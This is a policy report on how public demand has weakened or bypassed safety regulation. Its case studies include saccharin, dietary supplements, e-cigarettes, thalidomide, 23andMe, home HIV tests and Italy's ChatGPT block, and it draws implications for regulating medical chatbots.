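The FDA proposed banning saccharin in March 1977, after Canadian researchers found bladder cancer in rats fed very large amounts of it. Under the Delaney clause, a 1958 law, no food additive is considered safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. Saccharin was the only approved artificial sweetener left, because the FDA had banned cyclamate in 1969.

Shoppers rushed to stock up before the proposed saccharin ban. Time reported that diet soft drinks were a $1.5 billion business, and that saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and calls to some congressional offices. The FDA had tried to reassure people by saying a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the dose given to rats. This made the ban look absurd, and the industry repeated the figure in newspaper advertisements. But researchers normally use high doses to test for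 cancer, because a small risk wouldn't show up in a few hundred rats.

The Calorie Control Council, which represented makers of diet products, spent nearly $1 million on its campaign in less than a month, and diabetes charities organised letters from patients. In November Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which kept the FDA from restricting saccharin for 18 months and required warning labels. Congress repeatedly extended that period, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991. *Sweets for the Sweet* (1997), a history of the affair, calls it a "de facto national plebiscite". Congress had exempted saccharin from the rule rather than suspending the whole rule, so the FDA could not have enforced it against saccharin even if it had wanted to.

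Later research supported the public's demand to keep saccharin on sale. In 2000 the government took it off its list of suspected carcinogens because the tumours in rats arise in a way that doesn't apply to people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. In CSPI's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, the head of a consumer group objected that the government's scientific advisers had voted 4–3 against the change in 1997. The legislators who kept saccharin on sale in 1977 were responding to their mail, and nobody in Congress knew then how the rats had got their tumours, so it was luck that later research supported their decision.

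### Dietary supplements

Congress has loosened the rules on supplements twice. In April 1976 it passed the Proxmire amendment, which, according to an FDA history, stopped the agency from limiting the strength of vitamin and mineral pills or treating them as drugs only because of their strength.

The second campaign began in 1991, when the FDA proposed new rules on labels and health claims. Retailers feared that many of their products would become prescription drugs. According to a retailer's account in WholeFoods Magazine, Utah manufacturers and a local group of shopkeepers and customers drafted a bill and took it to Senator Orrin Hatch, who agreed on the spot to sponsor it. Health food stores then collected signatures from their customers. In one television advertisement, Mel Gibson reached for a bottle of vitamin C in front of agents with submachine guns. Natural Products Insider, a trade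 magazine, describes years of calls, letters and visits to Congress.

The *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* classed supplements as a kind of food. Makers didn't need approval before selling them, and the FDA could act against an unsafe product only once it was on sale. Annual sales grew from about $4 billion to more than $45 billion over the next 25 years, according to industry figures in AHPA's *Happy Birthday DSHEA*.

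The 1994 Act left it to the FDA to show that ephedra, a herb that contains stimulants, was unsafe, and the process was slow. Sellers promoted ephedra for weight loss and energy, and the FDA received reports of heart attacks and strokes. It proposed limits on the dose in 1997, but didn't have enough evidence to impose them. Ephedra became a national story in February 2003, when Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died after taking it. The FDA banned ephedra in 2004, and much of its evidence came from people who had been hurt.

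### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes reached American shops around 2007, but the FDA did not require review before sale until 2016. It then postponed the deadline for applications, and by the time they were due in 2020, millions of people were vaping habitually. A maker must show that its product benefits public health, which in practice means that it helps adult smokers quit without attracting teenagers.

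In March 2026 the GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, found more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette on sale, of which the FDA had authorised 39. The FDA believes that 54% of vapes sold are illegal, according to the Washington Examiner's *As illicit vapes flood the country*. The Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal* gives a much higher share. The Truth Initiative campaigns against nicotine, but even the FDA's figure means that illegal vapes outsell legal ones.

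Vape sellers have easily evaded government enforcement. In 2023 the maker of a disposable vape called Fume responded to an import ban by launching new products, and AP (2023) found that about 98% of its sales came from items not on the FDA's seizure list. That July, inspectors had to open more than two dozen containers by hand because shippers had labelled vapes as shoes and toys. Enforcement can hurt a single brand. By the end of 2023, after the FDA acted against Esco Bars, the brand's weekly sales were about two-thirds lower than expected. But HealthDay (2026) reported that the Justice Department took only 88 actions in the whole market between 2022 and 2025.

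On 5 May 2026 the FDA eased its own policy by authorising fruit-flavoured vapes for the first time, from the company Glas. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reported that smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but that mango and blueberry did no better than tobacco flavour. The FDA had previously required evidence that flavoured products had an extra benefit for adults. It waived that requirement for Glas because users must unlock each device, which the agency thought would keep teenagers away.

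Three days later, the FDA (2026) announced that it would not prioritise enforcement against certain unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches if their makers had applications under review. In August a federal appeals court overturned the agency's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured products, which the court considered a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court objected that the FDA had in effect made a rule without asking for public comment, and told the agency to reconsider the rule or adopt it properly. The judges did not decide whether the vapes were safe.

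The public had therefore bypassed the rule for years before the FDA partly suspended it. The effect on health is hard to judge, because trials have found that e-cigarettes help some smokers quit, but about 1.6 million American minors vape, and nobody has reviewed most of what they inhale.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sleeping pill, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 its American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the FDA for approval to sell it. The application looked routine, so the agency gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey (Warsh 2018).

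When Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, a drug could go on sale 60 days after an application unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor, so she kept finding the application incomplete and asking for more data. *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (Essinger and Koutzenko, 2019) reports that Merrell had ten million tablets ready and pressed her constantly. In November 1961 news spread that the drug was causing severe birth defects, and Merrell later withdrew its application.

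Thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The American cases occurred partly because Merrell had already given samples to more than a thousand doctors, which research rules then allowed. Congress responded in 1962 by strengthening drug review, requiring makers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

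Kelsey deserves her reputation, but the pressure she resisted came from a company. Few Americans had heard of thalidomide and there was no popular campaign for it, so the case is weak evidence that a regulator can withstand public demand.

### 23andMe

23andMe began selling health reports based on customers' saliva in 2007, and by 2013 it was advertising reports on more than 240 conditions and traits. On 22 November that year, the FDA sent a warning letter, *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013), ordering it to stop marketing the service. After more than five years of sales, the company had not finished the studies it needed for approval and had not started some of them, according to the passage of the letter quoted by the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. One of the FDA's worries was that a false result for a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have surgery she didn't need.

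23andMe stopped giving health reports to new customers, but it kept selling ancestry results and let people download their raw genetic data. Some people still got around the restriction by uploading that data to other websites for a medical interpretation.

In February 2015 the FDA authorised 23andMe's test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease. It also announced that it would exempt similar carrier tests from review, The Scientist reported. 23andMe relaunched its health service that October, and in April 2017 the FDA authorised its reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's (Brennan, *FDA Approves First DTC Tests Evaluating Genetic Risk Information*, 2017). The company first had to show that the tests were accurate and that ordinary people understood the reports. The FDA kept its rule in place, then narrowed it after seeing evidence.

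### The home HIV test

The FDA received the first application for a home HIV test in 1987 and denied it. From 1988 the agency refused even to consider such tests, because it feared that people who learned their result without a counsellor would react badly. In 1996 it allowed kits that let people take a sample at home, post it to a laboratory and get the result by phone or post.

In 2005 the FDA started considering HIV tests that people could do entirely at home, and it proceeded in stages. OraQuick, a rapid mouth-swab test, had been available to professionals since 2004. Its maker then had to study how well untrained people used it. Untrained users detected 93% of infections, compared with about 99% for professionals, Pharmaceutical Processing World reported. The FDA's advisers still voted 17–0 in favour, and the agency approved the test for home use on 3 July 2012.

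Fortune's *The quiet scandal of the HIV home test kit* (2012) argues that the FDA deprived everyone of valuable information because some people might take it badly, and forced them into clinics that were less private and often gave little counselling anyway. This objection grew stronger as treatment improved. Few treatments existed in 1988, but effective drug combinations were available by 1996, and the FDA's refusal lasted another nine years. In 2012 about 240,000 Americans had HIV without knowing it, and there were about 50,000 new infections a year. Nobody can tell how many infections an earlier test would have prevented. A test as easy to use as OraQuick may not have been possible in the 1980s, but the FDA's refusal gave companies little reason to develop one.

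### Fifteen cases side by side

The table uses the five outcomes from the start of the report. "In use" means that many Americans already had the product when the regulator acted. "Few suppliers" means that the authorities could in principle have stopped sales by acting against a handful of firms. The last two columns describe the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

| Case | Outcome | In use | Few suppliers | Quick, visible harm | Harm to others |
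|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Repealed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saccharin | Narrowed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supplements | Narrowed | Yes | No | Only ephedra | No |
| E-cigarettes | Bypassed, then partly suspended | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Thalidomide | Held | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 23andMe | Held, then narrowed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Home HIV test | Held until evidence came | No | Yes | No | Partly |
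| Dacey's probate guide | Narrowed | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Quicken Family Lawyer | Narrowed | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| LegalZoom | Bypassed in Missouri, narrowed in North Carolina | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| DoNotPay | Bypassed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Upsolve | Held | No | Yes | No | No |
| Laetrile | Bypassed | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIDS drugs | Narrowed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Right to Try Act, 2018 | Narrowed | No | Yes | No | No |

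Several entries are matters of judgement. A faulty will mostly hurts the heirs, so will-writing tools count as "partly" harmful to others. Mothers took thalidomide but their babies suffered most, and e-cigarettes harm teenagers who may be too young to choose well.

### Did people already have the product?

The best predictor of the outcome is whether people already had the product. The rule gave way in nine of the ten cases in which they did, and held in three of the five in which they didn't. Banning a familiar product takes something away from people who know what they are losing and can write to Congress about it, whereas refusing a new one leaves everybody as they were. Users also form their own opinion of the risk. Someone who has put saccharin in her coffee for twenty years without getting ill has what feels like better evidence than a study of rats, although she couldn't detect a small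 rise in cancer from her own experience.

23andMe is an exception, since the FDA stopped a service that had been on sale for more than five years. One reason may be that people buy a genetic test once, whereas drivers had to deal with the seat-belt interlock every time they started their cars. Existing 23andMe customers kept the reports they had paid for, so the ban affected people who had not yet bought a test.

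AIDS drugs are an exception to this pattern in the other direction, because the FDA loosened its rules before most patients had the drugs. The disease created the demand that habit created elsewhere, since activists could see friends dying while they waited. The 2018 Right to Try Act is a weaker exception, since so few patients got a drug through it.

People who ask chatbots about their health are more like drivers than like 23andMe's customers, because many return every month and would notice at once if the answers stopped.

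### Could a regulator stop the suppliers?

All four rules that held, and most of those that gave way, applied to one company or organisation that a regulator could identify and stop. The rule on saccharin gave way even though Sherwin-Williams was the only American producer. Rules gave way in eight of the 12 cases with few suppliers.

The number of suppliers explains how a rule gives way better than it explains whether it does. A large carmaker can't openly ignore a federal safety standard, so opponents of the seat-belt interlock had to get the law changed. Sellers of e-cigarettes and laetrile could keep selling without changing the law. Supplements fit this pattern less well, because their hundreds of makers and many small shops still went to Congress. The shopkeepers were unusually good organisers because they talked to their customers every day.

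LegalZoom and DoNotPay are the clearest exceptions, because each was a single company that the authorities could easily find, yet it went on selling legal documents. Regulators must be willing to stop a supplier as well as able to find it. This also applies to medical chatbots, since a few large companies run the most popular ones. The FDA stopped 23andMe's reports with one letter, but 23andMe had advertised a medical purpose, while OpenAI disclaims one. A ban would also push some users towards models that anybody can download, which may have no company behind them for regulators to contact.

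### Was the harm quick and visible?

These cases give little support to the idea that safety rules survive when people can see the harm they prevent. The harm from car crashes is about as quick and visible as any, yet Congress repealed the seat-belt interlock requirement. The rules on home HIV tests, genetic reports and Upsolve's volunteers all held, even though the harms they guarded against had no visible victims.

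Even thalidomide is a weaker example than it seems of a safety rule holding because harm was visible. Kelsey refused to approve the drug for more than a year before anyone in the United States knew about the birth defects. A good reviewer acts before harm appears, so visible harm can't explain why the rule holds during review.

Visible harm matters more afterwards, when it leads lawmakers to create or strengthen safety rules. Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs for safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Harm from thalidomide led to the 1962 law, and harm from ephedra led to its ban. If this is how safety rules get stronger, those on medical chatbots may stay weak for a long time, because the harm from bad advice is hard to trace.

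### Did the harm fall on other people?

Campaigners for laetrile, supplements and saccharin all appealed to freedom of choice, an argument that is weaker when other people bear the risk. But the cases in the table don't suggest that who bears the risk decides the outcome. The rule gave way in seven of the nine cases where the harm fell on the user, and in four of the five where it fell partly on others. Thalidomide is the only case where the harm fell mainly on others, so the table has no similar case to compare it with.

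E-cigarettes are the best evidence against this explanation. The FDA refused to authorise flavoured vapes largely to protect children, a reason most adults accept. In a poll that the Washington Examiner obtained, 70% of parents wanted stronger enforcement against illegal vapes. Flavoured vapes stayed on the shelves anyway, because a willing buyer and a willing seller can get round a rule whatever other people think.

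### What people could use instead

None of the four explanations accounts for the difference between saccharin and cyclamate. The FDA banned cyclamate in 1969 under the same food law and on similar animal evidence. 87% of people surveyed at the time were grateful to the government for protecting them. Only 16% felt that way about the saccharin ban eight years later, and 69% thought the danger was exaggerated.

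The obvious difference is that cyclamate users could switch to saccharin, whereas saccharin users had no other sweetener without calories. Americans' trust in government had also fallen between the two cases, after Vietnam and Watergate, so the comparison isn't perfect. It is still the closest to an experiment among these cases, because the regulator and the kind of product were the same. It suggests that the FDA could more easily restrict the use of general chatbots for medical advice if patients had an FDA-cleared chatbot that was nearly as good.

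### Rules that nobody fought

Eleven of the 15 rules gave way, but this sample overstates how often safety rules fail, because cases like these are recorded because people fought over them. The FDA rejects or sends back many applications without anyone writing to Congress, and most patients never learn that the product existed. Counting those applications would make the failure rate much lower.

The selection also distorts the cases of rules that held. Kelsey is famous because thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. Few people would remember a reviewer who had delayed a good drug for equally careful reasons. The home HIV test is a rare case in which somebody wrote about the harm done by keeping a rule in place.

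Other rules don't exist because regulators never proposed them. The Transportation Research Board found that NHTSA and the carmakers were still wary of intrusive seat belt reminders 30 years after the interlock. If the FDA has ever decided not to restrict a popular product because of its experience with saccharin, there is probably no public record of the decision.

With so few cases, any explanation can appear to fit by chance, especially when the person classifying the cases already knows the outcomes. The finding about prior use would be more convincing if it held for rules that someone chose without knowing their outcomes, preferably from several countries.

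### Who was asking?

Popular demand and industry lobbying often appear together and make each other more effective. Firms need voters to make their case look like a public cause, and voters rarely draft bills themselves. It helps to ask which came first, who wrote the bill, and who gained from it.

Of these cases, the interlock came closest to provoking a purely popular revolt, because drivers were angry that their cars wouldn't start and didn't need advertisements to persuade them. Much of the demand for saccharin was also real, since people were clearing the shelves within two weeks of the FDA's announcement, but the Calorie Control Council's advertisements shaped what they were angry about. They gave little weight to the FDA's offer to consider letting people buy saccharin over the counter as a drug and add it to their own food. That option might have satisfied many dieters, but it would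 have been disastrous for companies that sold diet drinks.

The push to loosen supplement rules started closer to the industry. The trade group AHPA calls the 1994 Act "consumer-driven", but by the retailer's own account manufacturers and shopkeepers prepared the bill before the mass campaign. New Hope Network's *DSHEA's past, present and future* (2008), also from the trade press, credits both lobbying and grassroots activism. Customers did want their vitamins, but the Act also freed sellers of untested stimulants from review, which customers were less likely to have wanted.

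E-cigarette buyers and lobbyists wanted different things. Buyers' favourites include disposable vapes from makers that often never applied to the FDA. In its May 2026 guidance, the FDA promised leniency to firms with applications under review, while firms without them remained its main enforcement targets. Subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds complained that slow reviews had delayed their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flooded the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

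The FDA issued the new guidance after months of complaints from industry lobbyists close to the White House and without a public comment period, AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported. Some of the agency's enforcement officials learned of it the night before. Millions of vapers had bypassed the rule for years without getting it changed, and the new policy was written to suit the companies that had applied to the FDA.

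## By what steps does demand weaken review?

Popular demand weakens review in two main ways. It makes each further month of delay more costly for the regulator, and it leads people to use the product anyway, so that the delay protects fewer of them. Either can end with somebody changing the rule or no longer enforcing it. The steps can come in almost any order, and few cases include all of them:

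- patients and journalists press the regulator to decide sooner;
- people use the product outside review while the regulator is still deciding;
- firms sign up large numbers of users before anyone has settled whether the rule applies;
- firms or users go to a place with weaker rules;
- the regulator stops enforcing the rule, and people come to rely on that;
- legislators override the regulator.

In most of these steps, users want the change and a firm does much of the work to get it. The main exception is using services outside the review process, because people can do that without a lobbyist.

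### Deciding when to stop gathering evidence

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has a detailed theory of why regulators approve products when they do. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), he treats drug review as an optimal stopping problem, in which the regulator chooses the best moment to stop gathering evidence and act. Each month, the FDA can approve a drug or wait and learn more. The waiting cost is what the regulator or the public loses each month the FDA waits. For the FDA, it comes mostly as complaints from patients, drug companies and the politicians they lobby.

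In Carpenter's model, the agency knows how well a drug works but not how dangerous it is. The danger, μ, is the number of people the drug would harm in a given period. The agency starts from the average danger of drugs in general, m, and then watches the trials. After t months in which it has observed a total harm of x, its best estimate of the danger is:

(m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

Here s measures how much drugs differ in danger, and σ² measures how noisy the trial results are. The estimate is a weighted average of the starting guess and the rate of harm in the trials, and the trials get more weight as time passes. The agency's remaining uncertainty is 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²), so an extra month of evidence reduces it much more early in a review than later.

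Approval gives the agency a one-time political payoff, A, but the drug's harm damages the agency's reputation in every later period, and Carpenter assumes that a recall can't repair the damage. If the agency discounts the future at a rate δ, a permanent harm of μ per period has a present value of μ/δ. The payoff from approval exceeds this harm when μ is below δA.

An agency that made only this comparison would approve a drug as soon as its estimated danger fell below δA. Carpenter shows that the agency should wait for a lower estimate, because the next trial could still reveal a serious problem and approval can't be taken back. As the agency becomes less uncertain, the estimate doesn't need to be as far below δA.

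Demand affects the decision through A, which rises with the number of patients and with what Carpenter calls the political multiplier, the number of citizens who will press the agency for each person who has the disease. When A is larger, the agency will accept more danger, so it approves sooner and on less evidence. In this model, organised patients can therefore lead the FDA to approve a drug that it would otherwise have wanted to study for longer.

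Carpenter also assumes that patients who already have a treatment for their disease press less hard for another. That fits the history of sweeteners, since Americans accepted the ban on cyclamate while they could still buy saccharin.

The model also shows that a pattern that benefits big companies is not proof that they lobbied for it. Its regulator has no bias towards any company, yet large, established firms get faster approvals. The FDA knows more about a company that has submitted many drugs, so it needs less evidence about its next drug, even if the company's safety record is somewhat worse than average.

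### Who notices delay, and who notices harm?

In a 2002 study, Carpenter tested how patients' influence affected actual approval times. Drugs for diseases that caused longer hospital stays tended to be approved faster, according to Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002). That is a sensible priority for a regulator with limited staff, but the FDA took longer to approve asthma drugs than arthritis drugs, even though asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays. Carpenter's explanation is that people with arthritis tend to be older, richer and more politically active, and that well-organised patients whose illness gets into the news tend to get drugs approved sooner.

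The comparison of two diseases is suggestive at best, since reviewers might reasonably take more care over drugs that many children use. But Carpenter rejected the idea that the FDA just favours drugs with large markets. If it did, Viagra would have been approved far faster than Gleevec, a breakthrough drug for a rare leukaemia, and it was not. This evidence suggests that the cause is patients more than firms. Some patient groups have ties to the drug industry, but Carpenter notes that the vast majority do not.

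People who study the FDA disagree about whether delay or harm is easier to see. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, argues in *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* that the FDA learned from thalidomide to wait, because officials get no credit for lives saved by speed. Carpenter similarly told the Gazette that the agency is slow because "it doesn't want to make visible mistakes". By contrast, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) points out that everyone can count approvals at once, while a drug's side effects may take years to appear.

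Both can be right about different products. A patient who has never heard of a drug won't complain that it is late, but AIDS activists in the 1980s could name the drugs they were waiting for. Harm is also easier to notice when it is unusual, like thalidomide's birth defects, than when it looks like an ordinary illness. Both considerations favour the release of medical chatbots, because users know exactly what they would lose and almost nobody can trace a late diagnosis to a chatbot's reassurance.

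### Deadlines

Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review a new drug. Complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led Congress to pass the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, according to *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson 2002). Companies began paying fees that the FDA spent on reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet target times. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months, and on urgent ones within six.

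A deadline attaches the otherwise vague harm of waiting to a specific date. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why this can distort a decision. Everyone sees a missed deadline immediately, and missing too many could cost the FDA fees that pay its staff. But the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and hard to measure, and it may appear only years later.

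In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of this effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, comparing drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or got a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. They first reported such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

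The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce these numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That July, Carpenter published a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. He admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records also omitted many. After the correction, the rate was 15% for the 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% for the other 226.

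The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The numbers are small, since 15% of 88 is about 13 drugs and 5% of 226 is about 11. Four or five missed warnings can therefore change the result a good deal. The two sides evidently counted deadline approvals differently, because 88 of 314 drugs is 28%, far from a vast majority.

The 2012 study had a longer sample and better evidence on timing. Urgent drugs were eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. This peak did not exist before Congress introduced deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had about three times the odds of a later black-box warning and nearly seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and his colleagues suspected that the FDA was cutting short its final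 work on labels and risk-management plans.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the safety result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They found clear errors in the data and factors that the analysis had ignored. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a professional interest in the answer, but Carpenter also had a published finding to defend.

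Cohen and colleagues provide a partial check by looking at deadlines that no law sets. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.64% of drugs in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death, even when the researchers compared drugs for the same disease in the same year. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews lead to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. But they could not measure how many patients gained from getting a drug sooner, so they don't claim that the rush did more harm than good overall.

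Strong evidence shows that regulators hurry before deadlines. The evidence that hurrying lets more dangerous drugs through is weaker, though it comes from two different kinds of deadline.

Review can also get faster without becoming less careful. In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 extra FDA staff. The source of the funding mattered much less. The 1992 Act provided reviewers and set deadlines, but only the deadlines gave the FDA a reason to end reviews early.

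Patients and drug companies both wanted that Act, so it is hard to say which group caused it. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* uses the term "disease-politics theorists" for scholars who credit patient groups, above all AIDS activists, with the changes in American drug review in the 1980s and 1990s. The activists made delay politically embarrassing. The companies paid the fees and gained from every month saved on every drug, including those no activist had asked for.

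### When people don't wait

Carpenter's model assumes that nobody can get the drug until the agency approves it. When people can, a simple formula shows how much protection is lost. A safety gate's value in a given month is:

N(1 − u)[qH − (1 − q)B] − K

The example below is invented, and its numbers describe no real product.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | People who would use the product if they could | 1,000,000 |
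| u | Share of them who use it outside review | 0, 0.5 or 0.6 |
| q | Chance that the product is unsafe | 0.3 |
| H | Loss to each user in a month if it is unsafe | $50 |
| B | Gain to each user in a month if it is safe | $10 |
| K | Monthly cost of the review | $4,000,000 |

Keeping one person away from the product prevents an expected $15 of harm (0.3 × $50) and forgoes an expected $7 of benefit (0.7 × $10), so the gate is worth $8 for each person it actually keeps out. If everyone waits, the gate is worth $8 million a month, or $4 million after paying for the review.

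| Share using it outside review | Value of keeping the rest out | Cost of review | Monthly value of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.0 million | $4.0 million | +$4.0 million |
| 0.5 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | 0 |
| 0.6 | $3.2 million | $4.0 million | −$0.8 million |

The product is equally dangerous in all three rows, and the gate loses value only because it holds back fewer people. A regulator can therefore be right about the danger and still have a gate that does more harm than good. Shares this high do occur. The FDA estimates that illegal vapes outsell legal ones in the United States, though that compares sales, not people. For a general chatbot, u is close to 1, because anyone can ask ChatGPT about a rash. A review that delayed only a new medical chatbot, and not the general ones, would keep almost nobody away from unreviewed advice.

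However, the formula is biased against review because it leaves out the value of what people learn from it. Suppose the review in the example takes six months and 60% of people use the product anyway. The gate loses $4.8 million over that time. If the review then correctly finds that the product is unsafe, and the regulator refuses it, the 400,000 people who waited will never use it and will avoid $20 million of harm a month. The chance of this outcome is 0.3, so the expected saving is $6 million a month. That saving exceeds the loss within a month of the review finishing, provided nobody would have discovered the danger otherwise. The saving is larger if some of the other 600,000 stop using the product when they hear the result.

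The formula's monthly calculation also leaves out the benefit of safer design, which reaches every user. A company that knows it must pass a test builds the product to pass it, as UpDoc's developers did when they kept the language model from setting the insulin dose.

Other omitted factors could strengthen or weaken the case for the gate. People who go around it may be the most skilled users, who would have come to little harm, or the most desperate. The product they find may be worse than the one under review, as when 23andMe's customers took their raw genetic data to other websites for interpretation. Harm to other people, such as a defendant who has to answer motions written by a chatbot, would have to be added to H.

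The formula also treats u as a fact about the public, but a firm can raise it. A company that releases a product with a disclaimer while regulators are still deciding increases the share of people who use it outside review, and can then argue that review would protect nobody.

### Italy's ChatGPT block

Italy was an early test of what people do when they lose an AI service. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority, citing privacy concerns, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare about 1,800 software developers in Italy with about 6,400 in Austria and France.

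In the first two working days of the block, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. The difference disappeared over the next three working days. The paper's summary calls this a 50% fall in output, which is too strong. The researchers found no significant change in three broader measures of the same developers' activity, and no significant change in any measure among developers who listed no organisation. Also, only about 2.4% of the developers who listed an organisation publish a release on a given day.

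The evidence on getting around the block is more relevant to review. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches were 52 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the researchers estimated from other EU countries. The increase averaged about 21 points over that week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that disguises where a user is, rose by roughly 10%. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, perhaps because websites can detect and block it more easily.

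None of this gives a value for u, because a search for a VPN doesn't show that anyone used one, and the researchers could not count the Italians who kept using ChatGPT. The searches do show that many Italians started looking for a way around the block within one working day. They were plainly acting on their own, since OpenAI had cut them off and was not helping them regain access. However, Italy had blocked the service over privacy, and people may be more cautious when a regulator warns that a product could injure them.

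ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and few people had built habits around it. A block today would interrupt far more people, but they would also have more alternatives, including models they can download and run on their own computers.

### Growing too big to ban

Some companies start with a business plan that depends on changing the law. Pollman and Barry (2017) call this "regulatory entrepreneurship" in their paper of that name. Their examples include Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy sports company DraftKings. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators act, and then call on their users for political support.

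Uber's dispute with New York in 2015 shows how the last of these works. Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of Uber and similar services. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed riders long waits or no cars and invited them to write to the city. Within about a week, the city had shelved the plan. Riders did like the service, but Uber chose the moment, wrote the message and invented the waiting times that alarmed them. In 2018, when the company was no longer so new and congestion had got worse, the city council passed a cap.

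In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter studied Uber's disputes in American cities, state legislatures and courts. They found that Uber first disregarded the existing taxi rules and then largely prevailed when politicians wrote new ones. They attribute this mainly to the company and found that customers and drivers had little independent power.

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more favourable to such firms and describes overlooked opportunities for "democratic feedback and dynamism" in their conduct. This view has some merit, since few legislators would have reconsidered taxi licensing if nobody had shown them an alternative, and a poll about a service that doesn't exist yet reveals little. But users can report only what they notice. Riders can judge whether a car came quickly, but not whether the driver's insurance would pay after a crash. Similarly,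 patients can't judge whether a chatbot's confident answer is correct.

General chatbots fit Pollman and Barry's definition only partly. OpenAI didn't need any medical law to change when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and users asked health questions without being invited to. By January 2026 the company fit the definition more closely, since it was publicising its number of health users while urging the FDA to clarify its policy. LegalZoom, which fought the North Carolina bar until the legislature narrowed the rule, is a better fit.

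### Moving to a more lenient place

A rule binds only where the regulator has authority. Laetrile patients went to clinics in Tijuana, and Montana now invites companies to sell drugs there that have passed only the first stage of testing. Access like this weakens review elsewhere even if few people make the trip. Patients at home can see that the product is available nearby, and the regulator finds it harder to justify waiting. In the 1970s, critics of the FDA noted that British regulators often let new drugs onto the market earlier, and called the difference a "drug lag".

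The comparison can mislead, because a place that skips review usually also collects little evidence about safety. Years of sales without a scandal may mean that a product is safe or that nobody checked for harm. Thalidomide seemed to have a good record for most of its first three years on sale in West Germany.

For drugs, the pressure comes from both patients, who are willing to travel, and sellers, who need somewhere lawful to sell. With software, the user doesn't have to travel and the company may not have to move. The Illinois ban on AI therapy, for instance, leaves residents free to use a general chatbot made in California.

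### Non-enforcement that becomes normal

A regulator that has stopped enforcing a rule can in theory start again at any time, but this gets harder every year. Companies invest and customers get used to the product, so enforcing the rule means taking something away from them.

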